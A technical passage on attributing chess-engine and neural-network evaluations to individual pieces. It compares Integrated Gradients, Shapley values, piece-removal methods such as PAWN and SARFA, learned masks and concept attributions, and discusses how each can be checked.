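All the credit for an entry in a piece plane or a mask therefore goes to the piece on that square, while the mover's rooks share the credit for a rook count equally. They get equal shares even if one rook is better than the other, because the count is the same whichever rook is on the board. But the equal split depends on the rooks appearing together. If one rook appeared first, and a first rook raised the network's evaluation more than a second, that rook would get more of the count's credit.

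When a material difference is 0, as with one bishop each, IG_k is also 0 and there is nothing to regroup. But if the average gradient G_k is not 0, one bishop should receive positive credit and the other an equal amount of negative credit. A program should therefore keep the average gradients as well as the entry attributions.

### A pawn endgame from entries to pieces

Suppose White, to move, has a king on e4 and pawns on a4 and h4, and Black has a king on e6 and a pawn on h5. The two h-pawns block each other, and no black pawn can stop White's a-pawn. The numbers in this example are invented. The network gives the position a value of +0.62 and the board with only the kings +0.02, so Integrated Gradients divides the difference of 0.60.

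Without a game record, the two boards differ in 134 entries of the 52-plane encoding. The table shows their attributions and the shares that go to each pawn.

| Plane and square | Attribution | White pawn a4 | White pawn h4 | Black pawn h5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's pawns, a4 | +0.24 | +0.24 | | |
| White's pawns, h4 | +0.06 | | +0.06 | |
| Black's pawns, h5 | −0.10 | | | −0.10 |
| White's mask, a4 | +0.10 | +0.10 | | |
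| White's mask, h4 | +0.02 | | +0.02 | |
| Black's mask, h5 | −0.04 | | | −0.04 |
| White's pawn count (2), all squares | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 | |
| Pawn difference (2 − 1), all squares | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Sum | +0.60 | +0.56 | +0.30 | −0.26 |

The pawn difference has a total attribution of +0.12. Each of the two white pawns gets +0.12 because it raised the difference by one, and the black pawn gets −0.12 because it lowered the difference by one. These shares add up to the total, even though each white pawn's share is as large as the total.

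Summing the same attributions by square would give a quite different map. The two broadcast planes contribute a total of 0.32, or 0.005 per square, so the map would have +0.345 at a4, +0.085 at h4 and −0.135 at h5, with the remaining 0.305 spread over the 61 squares without a pawn. The value at h4 is less than a third of that pawn's piece attribution, because most of the pawn's credit comes from being counted in the broadcast planes, which are spread over the whole board.

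If Black had a second pawn, the pawn difference would be 0, and the row for that difference would disappear from a table of entry attributions. But if the average gradient stayed the same, each white pawn in the plane would still get +0.12 and each black pawn −0.12.

### Planes that depend on several pieces

Some planes don't depend linearly on the presences. For example, the flag for opposite-coloured bishops is 1 only if both bishops are on the board. No rule of chess determines its value when each bishop is half present, so the researcher has to choose one, and the choice affects the attributions.

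| Plane | Choice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Multiply the two bishops' presences | The bishops share the flag's credit equally |
| | Switch the flag on when both presences pass 0.5 | The gradients miss the jump, so the attributions have the wrong sum |
| | Leave the flag on throughout | No bishop gets credit for it, and the baseline has the flag but no bishops |
| | Give the flag its own variable | Its credit appears as a separate item beside the pieces |
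| Checking pieces | Scale each mark with the checking piece | The checking piece gets all the credit |
| | Also let pieces in between block the check | Blockers get credit for preventing checks |
| Last moves | Scale each move with the piece that made it | Moves by pieces since captured have no owner |
| | Leave the moves in place | The baseline records moves by pieces that aren't there |
| | Erase the moves | The attributions explain the position without its game record, which may have a different value |

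Multiplying the two presences is the best default for the bishop flag, because it gives the right value on every real board and changes smoothly between them. Taking the smaller presence also gives the right value on real boards, but the whole path would then run along a kink, as it does for max(x, y).

In the Miller–Saidy endgame, suppose the flag raises White's value by 0.20 at every point of the path, because opposite-coloured bishops make a draw more likely. With multiplication, the white bishop on f1 and the black bishop on e3 each receive +0.10 through the flag. Black's bishop may still have a negative attribution overall, but the part it receives through the flag favours White, as a strong player would expect.

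The second rule for checking pieces can give credit through a plane that is empty at both ends of the path. Suppose White, to move, has a king on e1 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a rook on e8. The pawn blocks the check, so the rook's mark is its own presence times one minus the pawn's presence. This product is 0 both on the kings-only board and in the position, but 0.25 halfway between them. If a full mark would lower White's value by a constant 0.30, the rook gets −0.15 and the pawn gets +0.15 for shielding the king. Ordinary IG gives this plane no credit. The simpler rule, which scales marks only with the checking piece, would leave the plane empty along the whole path. The pawn would then get credit for shielding the king only through other planes.

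Each castling right should fade with its rook, and an en-passant square with the pawn that just advanced, because neither means anything without that piece. The checkerboard, the repetition count and the no-progress count don't belong to any piece, so if they keep their actual values in the baseline, they receive no attribution, and whatever they contribute on their own becomes part of f(kings only).

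### Half-present pieces, fixed kings and empty squares

Halfway along the path in the pawn endgame, White has half a pawn on a4 and half a pawn on h4. White's pawn count then corresponds to one pawn, which is common in the training data, but the pawn plane holds two values of 0.5, which never occur there. Each of the three pieces other than the kings can be fully present or absent, which gives eight possible boards. The path passes through only two of them, the kings-only board and the full position.

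The piece attributions depend on how the network responds to the boards between the baseline and the real position. Recording the evaluation at each step takes no extra computation and can help reveal problems. If the value falls to −0.70 on its way from +0.02 to +0.62, the attributions largely reflect the network's response to boards that can't exist. A steady rise shows no obvious problem, but it doesn't prove the attributions are sound, since the individual gradients could still be strange in ways that cancel in the sum. Training on positions with randomly faded pieces would expose a network to such inputs, but it would produce a different network from the one to be explained.

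Another option is to add the pieces one at a time. The integral for each piece is then the evaluation after adding it minus the evaluation before, so half-present pieces no longer affect the result. But the result now depends on the order in which the pieces are added, and it can be computed by comparing whole boards, without gradients.

The kings never receive credit, because they stand on the same squares in the baseline and in the position. An exposed king can matter a great deal, but its effect appears in the attributions of the pieces that attack or defend it. To find out what a king's placement contributes, a researcher has to choose another square to compare it with. For example, a variable could move White's king gradually from e1 to g1 by lowering the e1 entry while raising the g1 entry. Its attribution would be the credit for having the king on g1 rather than e1, and a different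 starting square could give a different result.

The kings-only board is a more sensible baseline than an empty one, but the network has had almost no training on it either. A game ends in a draw as soon as only the kings remain, so training games contain almost no such positions in which a player had to move. The correct value is 0, but the network may output something else. Anyone publishing piece attributions should report the network's output for this baseline, since an error in it changes the total divided among the pieces.

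Empty squares also get no credit, even when they open a file for a rook. Adding a variable for an absent piece can address this, such as a white pawn on e3 that is present in the baseline and absent in the position. But someone has to decide which absent pieces matter. The pawn endgame has 59 empty squares, which gives 558 ways to add one piece other than a king, excluding pawns on the first and last ranks.

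### Eight copies of the board

Networks in the style of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero add another difficulty because they receive earlier positions as well as the current one. lczerolens encodes the input to Leela's networks as 112 planes. Each of the eight positions takes up 13 planes, 12 for the pieces and one for repetitions. The other eight hold castling rights, the side to move and similar facts.

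A piece can therefore have up to eight entries, one for each board in the history, at the square it occupied at the time. One of the library's example positions has a black knight on d4 that arrived from f5 two half-moves earlier. The knight has an entry at d4 on each of the two most recent boards and at f5 on each of the two before that. The remaining four boards are blank because the example's game record covers only four positions.

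The most natural rule is to fade the knight on all the boards together, so that its attribution is the sum of the four entries. This requires tracking each piece through its moves, including pawns that promote. Pieces captured within the last eight boards also need a rule, since they still appear on the older boards. If captured pieces get their own variables, some credit goes to pieces that are no longer in the game.

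Fading only the current board is easier, but the baseline then shows a full set of pieces one half-move ago and two bare kings now. If the network gets some of its information about a piece from the older boards, the effect of that information is counted in the baseline's value instead of the piece's attribution.

A third approach removes the history first. lczerolens can repeat the current board eight times or leave the seven older boards blank. Both options simplify the regrouping, but they can change the evaluation, so the attributions may no longer add up to the value that the network gave the position in the game.

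In other respects, Leela's encoding is easier to handle than the 52-plane one. It has no masks, material counts or bishop flag, so each entry in a piece plane belongs to exactly one piece and its attribution doesn't have to be shared.

### What the existing tools draw

The software for such a calculation already exists. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library that applies IG, plain gradients and other methods to any network written in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. In TDHook's *Getting Started*, the user supplies an input and a baseline and gets back attributions in the same shape as the input. If the user combines the encoder and the chess network into one model that takes the list of presences as input, the library returns one attribution per piece. The user can also run IG on the planes and then regroup the entries.

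lczerolens, also by Poupart, provides the chess networks and their planes. Its own board encoder can't handle fractional presences, because it compares each square with each piece type and writes either 1 or 0. However, lczerolens' *Load models and encode inputs* shows that the library makes the finished planes available before the network runs, so a researcher could scale a piece's entries at that point.

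The libraries' chess tutorials do something much simpler. TDHook's *Chess Value Saliency* uses a network that imitates human players. The network gives the side to move a 0.54 probability of winning, 0.12 of drawing and 0.34 of losing. The tutorial draws one map for the network's preferred move and one for each of these probabilities. According to the tutorial, the maps show how much each square matters to the network's output.

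They don't show that, because all four draw only the plane with index 1. lczerolens numbers the planes from 0 in the order pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen, king, with the mover's pieces first, so index 1 is the plane of the mover's knights. Labels in two other lczerolens notebooks match this order. The notebook on heatmaps labels index 1 "N", and *Encode Boards* describes index 3 as "our rooks". In the tutorial's position, Black is to move and has one knight, on d4. The tutorial doesn't draw the planes that contain the other 11 pieces, including White's queen.

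The tutorial uses a method called saliency rather than IG. In lczerolens' notebook, the same function called in the same way produces plain gradients, so the tutorial's maps most likely show plain gradients too. In that case, the colour at d4 shows how the output would change if the knight there became slightly more or less present. The colour on every other square shows the effect of adding a small fraction of a black knight there, even if the square already holds a white queen. Saliency has no baseline, and its numbers don't add up to the win probability or to any change in it.

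The three probability maps are also hard to compare. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 at every square, and any two maps determine the third. But the tutorial scales each map by its own largest absolute value, which hides this relation and means the same colour can stand for different values in different maps.

Poupart's paper interprets a similar pair of maps piece by piece. In the paper's position, Black mates in two moves by playing a rook from e3 to e1 and then to a1. The tutorial's position allows the same mate, so it is probably the same position. The paper's network, however, imitates stronger players. For the win probability, Poupart reports high positive saliency for Black's attacking pieces and for White's queen, and says the queen's saliency is high because the knight threatens to capture it.

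The paper names the outputs behind the maps but not the input planes. If its win map also came from the knight plane, the colour on the queen's square, c6, would be about a black knight there, not the queen. A positive value would make sense on that reading too, since capturing the queen would put a black knight on c6. The paper's interpretation holds only if the map took each square's number from the plane of the piece standing there. Poupart does acknowledge that saliency has limited predictive power.

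### Square tokens

In Chessformer, the square-token transformer by Monroe and colleagues, each token has 12 numbers for every board in the input, one for each piece type of each player. All 12 are 0 except for a 1 marking the piece on that square, if there is one. The input contains the current board and seven earlier ones, so each token has 96 of these numbers. Removing a piece changes at most eight numbers in the whole input, one per board, and no other piece shares them. The piece's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers.

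When earlier positions are missing, Chessformer repeats the earliest one it has. For a position without a game record, all eight numbers are therefore in the same token and are easy to add up.

The version that predicts human moves, Maia-3, also attaches 256 numbers to every token to represent the two players' ratings. These make up 16,384 of the 22,528 input numbers, or about 73%. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients could assign much of the credit to the ratings. With a kings-only baseline that keeps the ratings the same, they get no credit, and the full difference in output is assigned to the pieces. The version for Leela has auxiliary inputs instead, which need the same treatment as castling rights and move counts in a stack of planes.

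The bookkeeping is simpler mainly because Chessformer has no masks, material counts or flags, and less because its tokens are squares. A stack of 96 piece planes would contain the same piece entries in a different arrangement and would be just as easy to regroup. Square tokens matter more inside the network, where activations stay attached to squares. Litman's *one attention head carries knight forks in a chess* introduces chessformer_lens, a tool for examining Maia-3. The tool concentrates on these internal parts, and IG isn't among its listed functions.

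Adding up the attributions for all 96 numbers of a token can still combine credit for different pieces. If a bishop has just captured a knight on e5, the e5 token contains the bishop on the current board and the opponent's knight on the previous board. Half-present pieces also remain a problem, because Chessformer, like the other networks, was trained only on whole pieces.

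## What do methods that remove pieces show?

A researcher can avoid half-present pieces by taking whole pieces off the board and evaluating what is left. This needs no gradients, so it also works for an engine like Stockfish, whose search has none. But the resulting positions may be illegal, and a piece's effect depends on which other pieces are still there.

### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest method removes one piece at a time. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), a Stockfish developer added this method to the engine's eval command, which evaluates a position without a search. The command removes a piece, evaluates the board, puts the piece back and displays its estimated value on its square.

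Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, used the same idea on a large scale. They define the value of piece x in position P as

v_x = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is the evaluation in centipawns by Stockfish 17, searching to depth 20. They calculated over 12 million of these values from recent grandmaster games and trained a network to predict them from the board. Its predictions were off by about 65 centipawns on average, compared with 78 for a predictor that knew only the piece's type, colour and square. For example, their network valued a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns to Black when White's pawns blocked it, and at 950 in another game where it supported an attack. The simpler predictor gave both bishops 539.

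When Tang and colleagues took the median for each piece type and set the pawn to 1, they got 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. They suspect the low figures come from Stockfish's scale, which developers have calibrated to the chances of winning since version 15.1. Once a player is down a knight or bishop, each further loss of material changes the expected result less. If so, the low figures reflect the same flattening that made a plain gradient misleading for the three extra queens, and don't mean that Stockfish underrates queens.

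Tang and colleagues skip a piece if removing it leaves an illegal board. In a position from the tiebreaks of the 2023 world championship, White is to move and Black has just put a rook on g6, between White's bishop on e4 and Black's king on h7. Without the rook, Black would be in check on White's turn, so the rook gets no value. Only 1% of values are missing, because of illegal boards and some unstable engine results, but they include the values of pieces that shield a king, which can be among the most important on the board.

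### Averaging over many boards

Spinnato measures a piece's effect on many boards with different sets of other pieces, and averages the results. The piece attribution is the Shapley value

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [p(S with i) − p(S)]

Here n is the number of pieces other than the kings, and S runs over all sets of these pieces that do not include piece i. |S| is the number of pieces in S, and p(S) is White's win probability on a board with only the pieces in S and both kings. The side to move and the castling rights normally stay the same.

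The weights correspond to starting with only the kings and adding the other pieces one at a time, in random order. The weight of S is the probability that the pieces added before piece i are exactly those in S, so φ_i is the average change in p when piece i is added. The attributions add up to p for the position minus 0.5, the value Spinnato assigns to the kings-only board.

In Spinnato's smallest example, White is to move and has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, against a king on c7 and a queen on c6. The three pieces other than the kings give eight boards, with these values of p:

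| White's rooks | With Black's queen | Without Black's queen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| e4 only | 0.277 | 0.983 |
| e3 only | 0.283 | 0.980 |
| Neither | 0.017 | 0.500 |

Adding the queen first, as happens in a third of the orders, lowers p by 0.483. Adding it last, in another third, lowers p by 0.497. In the remaining third, it is added after one rook and lowers p by 0.706 or 0.697, depending on which rook. The average is −0.56, and the same calculation gives each rook +0.28. These attributions add up to zero, which is correct because p is 0.5 both with all the pieces and with none. Removing each piece alone from the full board would give −0.497 for the queen and +0.217 and +0.223 for the rooks, which add up to −0.057.

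Some of the boards are illegal because the player who is not to move is in check. Spinnato then switches the side to move. If the board is still illegal, as when both kings are in check, he assigns it a p of 0.5. This fallback can give a piece credit that has nothing to do with chess. If White is winning with p = 0.98 and removing a pawn exposes both kings to check, p drops to 0.5 and the pawn appears to be worth 0.48 on that board.

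### A pawn in the way and a trapped rook

Spinnato gives a white pawn on f4 as an example of a piece that hurts its own side. White has a king on c4, a queen on a8 and a rook on f3. Black has a king on f7, a queen on g1, a rook on d7 and four pawns around the king. Black is winning (p = 0.031). The f4 pawn receives −0.16 because it blocks White's rook.

Spinnato's blog post gives the full position, with White to move. Without the pawn, the rook gives check on White's own turn, so the board is illegal. The rule then gives the move to Black, who is checkmated. Removing the pawn therefore raises p from 0.031 to almost 1, but it also changes whose turn it is. No legal board could separate the two effects, and Tang and colleagues' rule would not assign the pawn a value.

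The pawn's removal effect is about −0.97, six times its Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because the mate also needs White's queen and rook and the black pawns that block their king's escape, and all of these come before the f4 pawn in only a few of the random orders. Spinnato warns that an attribution of this kind is not the change that removing the piece would cause.

The same averaging affects the trapped rook. In this example each side has a rook and four pawns, and White is winning with p = 0.975. White's rook on b2 receives +0.56, while Black's rook on b5 receives only −0.32. Spinnato explains the smaller figure by the pawns that restrict Black's rook. The difference of 0.24 makes up half of White's advantage over an even position. But the average includes many boards where some of those pawns are missing. If it takes three particular pieces to trap a rook, all three arrive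 before it in only a quarter of the orders. In the other three quarters, the rook gets credit for freedom it doesn't have in the game, so 0.32 may overstate its value.

The averages can still show effects that counting material would not. In another example, White's bishop pins Black's queen against the king, and the queen receives −0.23, slightly smaller in magnitude than the −0.27 of Black's rook. The position has four pieces besides the kings, so the calculation needs only 16 boards.

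A small attribution is harder to interpret, because p measures how likely White is to win and is close to 1 for both quick and slow wins. A piece that turns a slow win into a mate in two would therefore receive very little credit, just as an irrelevant piece would. In a mate-in-two puzzle, White's knight receives +0.02, and Spinnato suggests that a solver could ignore the knight, but the small attribution alone doesn't show this.

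### Stockfish and Leela on the same position

Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. For Stockfish, White's rook on f6 has an attribution of +0.41 and Black's queen on h8 has one of −0.30. For Leela, the attributions are +0.35 and −0.35. Spinnato concludes that the rook counts for much more than the queen in Stockfish's evaluation, while the two count about equally in Leela's.

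These differences of 0.05 and 0.06 are small enough that sampling error and noise matter. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which gives 65,536 possible boards, and Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 of them. Measuring one effect takes two boards, so each piece gets about 312 measurements if the program divides them evenly. If a piece's effect varies from board to board with a standard deviation of 0.3, each attribution has a standard error of about 0.017. The difference between two engines would then have a standard error of about 0.024 if their samples were independent. Stockfish 17.1 also gets only a tenth of a second for each altered board, which adds noise.

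The two engines may also use different centipawn scales. Stockfish's overall p of 0.906 corresponds to 616 centipawns on the Lichess curve, and Leela's 0.671 corresponds to 194, though part of this gap may be a real difference in their evaluations of the position. Attributions calculated from each engine's own win probabilities would be easier to compare.

### Kings, cost and search

Methods that remove pieces also give the kings no credit, because engines can't evaluate a board without them. In a position from a game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, the best move is a quiet king move to g1 by White. Spinnato uses this position to show that the method can't assign importance to the king, even when the king's placement decides the game.

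Computing time also limits these methods. Spinnato considers about 14 pieces manageable, which takes around five minutes on a laptop. Fourteen pieces give 16,384 boards, more than the cap of 10,000, so even these attributions are estimates. The starting position has 30 pieces besides the kings, which give over a billion boards. Evaluating them all at a tenth of a second each would take more than three years.

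Most of this time goes into the search. At 53.54 microseconds per position, the 52-plane network of Czech and colleagues could evaluate all 16,384 boards in about a second, and all boards of a 20-piece position in about a minute. A network also returns a value for an illegal board, so the program wouldn't have to switch the side to move, although the network wouldn't have been trained on such boards. Shapley values for the network's own output are therefore practical in most endgames without sampling. Unlike Spinnato's attributions, they would not include the effects of a search.

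### Whole pieces and half-present pieces

Suppose that a and b mark the presence of two pieces and that an evaluator computes

f = ab²

On real boards, f is 1 if both pieces are present and 0 otherwise, as when a rook and a bishop can give mate only together. Removing either piece alone lowers f from 1 to 0, so each appears to be worth 1, and the two effects add up to twice the evaluation.

SHAP gives each piece ½ because adding the first piece doesn't change f, adding the second raises it to 1, and both orders are equally likely.

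Integrated Gradients gives a third to a and two thirds to b, as in the earlier example of q² × r, because its path passes through inputs in which pieces are only partly present.

The next table adds an evaluator without the exponent, an evaluator for which either piece is enough, and the earlier example of a pawn p that blocks a rook r.

| Evaluator | Removing one piece | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
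|---|---|---|---|
| ab² | a: 1, b: 1 | a: ½, b: ½ | a: ⅓, b: ⅔ |
| ab | a: 1, b: 1 | a: ½, b: ½ | a: ½, b: ½ |
| a + b − ab | a: 0, b: 0 | a: ½, b: ½ | a: ½, b: ½ |
| 0.1p + 0.5r − 0.2pr | p: −0.1, r: +0.3 | p: 0, r: +0.4 | p: 0, r: +0.4 |

Removing one piece at a time gives too much credit to pieces that need each other and none to pieces that can replace each other. But it is the only one of the three methods that shows that the pawn in the last row does harm. SHAP gives that pawn zero because the benefit of adding it before the rook cancels the harm of adding it afterwards.

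SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree in the last three rows because both split a product of distinct presences equally among its pieces. In a product of k presences, SHAP gives each piece 1/k, the probability that it arrives last and completes the product. The gradient with respect to that piece is α^(k−1) at point α on the straight line, which averages 1/k, so Integrated Gradients gives it the same share. Any function of whole boards can be written as a sum of such products. If a network's value followed this formula between whole boards too, the two methods would agree on every piece. With the same network and the same kings-only baseline, any difference between them must therefore come from the network's response to fractional pieces, apart from numerical error.

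### Explaining a move instead of an evaluation

Spinnato intends the attributions as a teaching aid but did not test them with players in a controlled study. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports a study with players, but its method, SARFA, explains why an engine chose a particular move.

SARFA removes one piece at a time and asks the engine to score every move that is legal both before and after the removal. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which divides e^score for each move by the sum over all moves. The saliency of a piece then combines two numbers:

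- Δp is the drop in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears.
- K measures how little the other moves change relative to one another. It equals 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of shares differ. If the other moves keep their relative shares, D is 0 and K is 1.

The saliency is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is small if either is small. In the made-up example below, the chosen move scores 2 and two other moves score 1 and −2.

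| Piece removed | New scores | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen that every move relies on equally | −7, −8, −11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight that only the chosen move needs | 0, 1, −2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Enemy pawn that prevents the third move | 2, 1, 3 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Removing the queen lowers every score by nine points, which leaves the shares unchanged, so the queen has zero saliency. An attribution of the evaluation would give this queen a lot of credit. The two kinds of map can therefore disagree completely without either being wrong. SARFA's scores also run from 0 to 1, so they don't show which player a piece helps.

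Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map, a map from SARFA, or a map from one of two earlier methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA's lead of 16 percentage points over no map is nearly three standard errors if each condition had about 150 of the 600 attempts, although attempts by the same player are not independent. Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map. The paper's text describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than none, which contradicts the paper's own numbers.

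The study shows that SARFA's maps are useful hints, but not that they describe how the engine reached its decision. Stockfish had already found a move when the program drew the map, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in that move reveals part of the solution.

Puri and colleagues also assembled 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that matter for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's maps matched the experts' choices better than the two older methods' maps did. But the experts marked what matters in the position, and an engine could find the same move for other reasons.

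SARFA removes one piece at a time, so it can miss interchangeable pieces, just as the simplest method can. If either of two defenders is enough to make a move work, removing one changes nothing, and neither gets any credit. SARFA also can't credit an empty square, and Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to address this.

### Removing pieces from a picture, or only from the computation

In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to colour the squares of the best move in a picture of a chessboard. They then removed one piece at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its move fell.

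In one puzzle, the model sacrifices a rook on h6, which forces mate in three. Its confidence depends on the queen, which later gives the final checks, and on the bishop and pawn that cover the king's escape squares. With a white bishop added on c3, the queen can mate at once on h8, and the model switches to that move. Its confidence then depends most on the new bishop, which guards h8, and on Black's own pawn on g6, which blocks the king's only escape. If either piece is removed, the queen move is no longer mate, so the drop in confidence is justified.

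One puzzle is weak evidence, but Razlighi and colleagues also changed single pieces in thousands of positions. When the best move stayed the same, the image model kept its move 82.3% of the time. When the best move changed, the model found the new one 39.5% of the time and kept its old move 35.3% of the time. The model therefore responds to the right pieces much more often than it would if it copied moves from similar training positions, but it still misses many changes.

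Another way to test a piece's role is to leave it on the board and interrupt the information that the network takes from its square. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this in a position where a queen move to h7 gives mate because a bishop on d3 controls that square. The paper identifies three internal features that carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection lowered the probability of the queen move from 28.75% to 23.35%, and pushing the features strongly in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.7%.

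This avoids illegal boards and keeps the material the same. However, the smaller drop does not measure the bishop's full contribution, because other features may carry the same information. The larger drop does not measure it either, because it reflects more than the loss of information.

### Masks that a network learns

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, doubt that removing a piece from the board can isolate that piece's contribution. Explanations based on small changes assume that the altered input remains close to the original, but two chess boards can look nearly identical and be completely different positions.

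Hammersborg and Strümke also tried Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activity in one of a network's internal layers and turns the result into a heat map. The maps highlighted pieces that matter but left out others. The researchers consider it safe to assume that the omitted pieces also affected the network's output.

Their alternative hides pieces during training. A second network, the masker, takes the position as input and gives each entry in the 12 piece planes a probability of staying visible. The program draws a random mask from these probabilities and passes only the visible entries to the chess network. The two networks train together to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing chess network, with a penalty on the number of visible entries. The masker therefore learns to hide entries the chess network does not need, and its probabilities serve as the map.

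This solves one problem with removal, because the chess network trains on boards with missing pieces and learns to handle them. The program also guarantees that a hidden entry never reaches the network directly. But the result explains the new network rather than the one it imitates, and it concerns the choice of move rather than the evaluation.

A low probability also doesn't mean that a piece is unimportant. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the black king that White has to mate received a low probability. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the network could infer the king's usual square from the pieces around it, and the probability rose when they moved the king to a less common square. The map therefore shows which pieces the network needs as input, and the network doesn't need a piece whose position is predictable.

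The mask itself may also convey information. The masker receives the whole board as input, so it could learn to hide a certain pawn only when the king stands on g8, and the chess network could learn to infer the king's position from the hidden pawn. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that the penalty may lead to information being obscured instead of removed. The guarantee covers only individual entries, so it does not limit what the chess network can infer from the pattern of the mask.

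### Credit for concepts

Shapley values can also divide an evaluation among chess concepts. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) describes work with Yngvi Björnsson that compares Stockfish's neural network with its older hand-written evaluation, a sum of 13 terms. They fitted a weighted sum of these terms to each version's evaluations, then calculated Shapley values for the terms.

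| Concept | Neural network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

Unlike channel averages, these values do not separate rooks from bishops. A rook that attacks the enemy king may contribute to material, mobility, threats and king safety at once. None of these figures shows how much of the credit belongs to that rook, or what happens in a particular position.

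King safety gets less than a quarter as much credit in the neural network as in the hand-written evaluation. This doesn't prove that king safety matters less to the network's evaluations, because the weighted sum explains only about half of their variation, and the network may assess king safety through features that the old formula lacks. Pálsson shows two positions where the hand-written evaluation scores the attacker as better, mainly because of king safety, while the network correctly scores the defender as better. The researchers picked positions where the two evaluations disagreed, so these examples can't show which is right more often, but they do suggest that the network assesses king safety in a different way.

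## How can a piece attribution be checked?

A piece attribution can be checked against chess, by testing whether the pieces with the most credit decide the position, and against the network, by testing whether those pieces drive its output. An attribution can pass either check and fail the other. For a strong network the two usually agree, but when the network misjudges a position, an attribution that correctly shows what drove the output should look wrong to a chess player.

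Experts' markings can omit a piece that strongly affects a network's output. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives a position in which White's queen can mate by taking a pawn on h7. White also has a pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. With the g2 pawn on the board, Leela's network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and a slightly higher one to a capture on g7. Without the pawn, the mating move's probability rises to 91.7%. A map of what lowers this probability therefore has to include the g2 pawn, but chess experts marking the important pieces, as they did for SARFA's puzzles, would leave it out.

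### Checkmates as a reference

Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, tested Integrated Gradients on chess. They took 30 million positions from games played on Lichess in May 2021 and labelled each one as no check, check or checkmate, with about ten million in each class. The rules of chess determine the label, so a program can work out which squares justify it. These squares serve as the reference for an attribution, which Mücke and Pfahler call "near ground-truth" because the same label can have several valid explanations.

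They then trained a small convolutional network on the 12 piece planes. It classified 99.02% of 10,000 held-out positions correctly. For each attribution method, they computed a number for each of the 768 input entries and kept the largest absolute value on each square, which discards the signs.

The table shows how closely three of the methods matched the reference. It lists correlations, calculated as 1 minus the correlation distances that the paper reports. Feature ablation sets one entry at a time to zero and records the change in the output.

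| Class | Squares in the reference | Integrated Gradients | Feature ablation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Squares that the opponent's pieces control | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Check | Origin and target squares of all legal moves | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Checkmate | Pieces whose removal would end the mate | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

On checkmates, IG had the lowest Euclidean distance of all the methods, 2.78, against 10.22 for ablation. Ablation did better by correlation distance, with 0.05 against 0.30 for IG. Correlation distance is the better guide, because Euclidean distance depends on the scale of the values as well as their pattern, and Mücke and Pfahler evidently compared the maps without rescaling them. The largest gap on any one square between an IG map and the reference averaged 1.95, and it could not exceed 1 if both maps ran from 0 to 1.

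Without rescaling, Euclidean distance favors small attributions. A blank map has a distance of √k from a reference with k marked squares. For a mate with seven essential pieces, that distance is 2.65, a better score than IG's average.

Blank maps may have influenced the paper's overall verdict, which favours Guided Grad-CAM, a relative of the Grad-CAM method that Hammersborg and Strümke tried. One of the two versions of Guided Grad-CAM has the lowest Euclidean distance on checks, but the results include no correlation value for it on that class. Correlation is undefined for a map with the same value on every square, so some of this version's maps were probably blank.

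Ablation scores almost perfectly on checkmates because it applies nearly the same test as the reference. The reference marks a piece if removing it undoes the mate, and ablation removes a piece and measures whether the network still classifies the position as mate. If the classifier is accurate, the two must largely agree. The score therefore confirms that the network responds to the right removals, but it doesn't show that ablation explains networks better than IG does.

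Like other methods that remove one piece at a time, the reference misses interchangeable pieces, such as two that guard the same escape square. A method that gave both some credit would score lower as a result.

IG's failure on positions without check is partly due to the test's design. The squares that the opponent controls are mostly empty, and IG with an all-zero baseline can't assign attribution to an empty square. The paper does not specify the baseline, but multiplying each entry by its gradient, which can't assign attribution to an empty square either, gave almost exactly the same distance, 1.05. Mücke and Pfahler conclude that the network must use other criteria to rule out a check. IG's result alone can't establish this, but they may be right, since plain gradients can highlight empty squares and still reached a correlation of only 0.08.

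### Two pawns that the maps missed

In one of the paper's examples, Black's queen on h5 mates the white king on h3. The mate depends on Black's pawn on f4, which guards g3, and White's own pawn on g2, which blocks an escape square. IG and the three other methods in the figure all highlight the queen and the king but give both pawns little credit.

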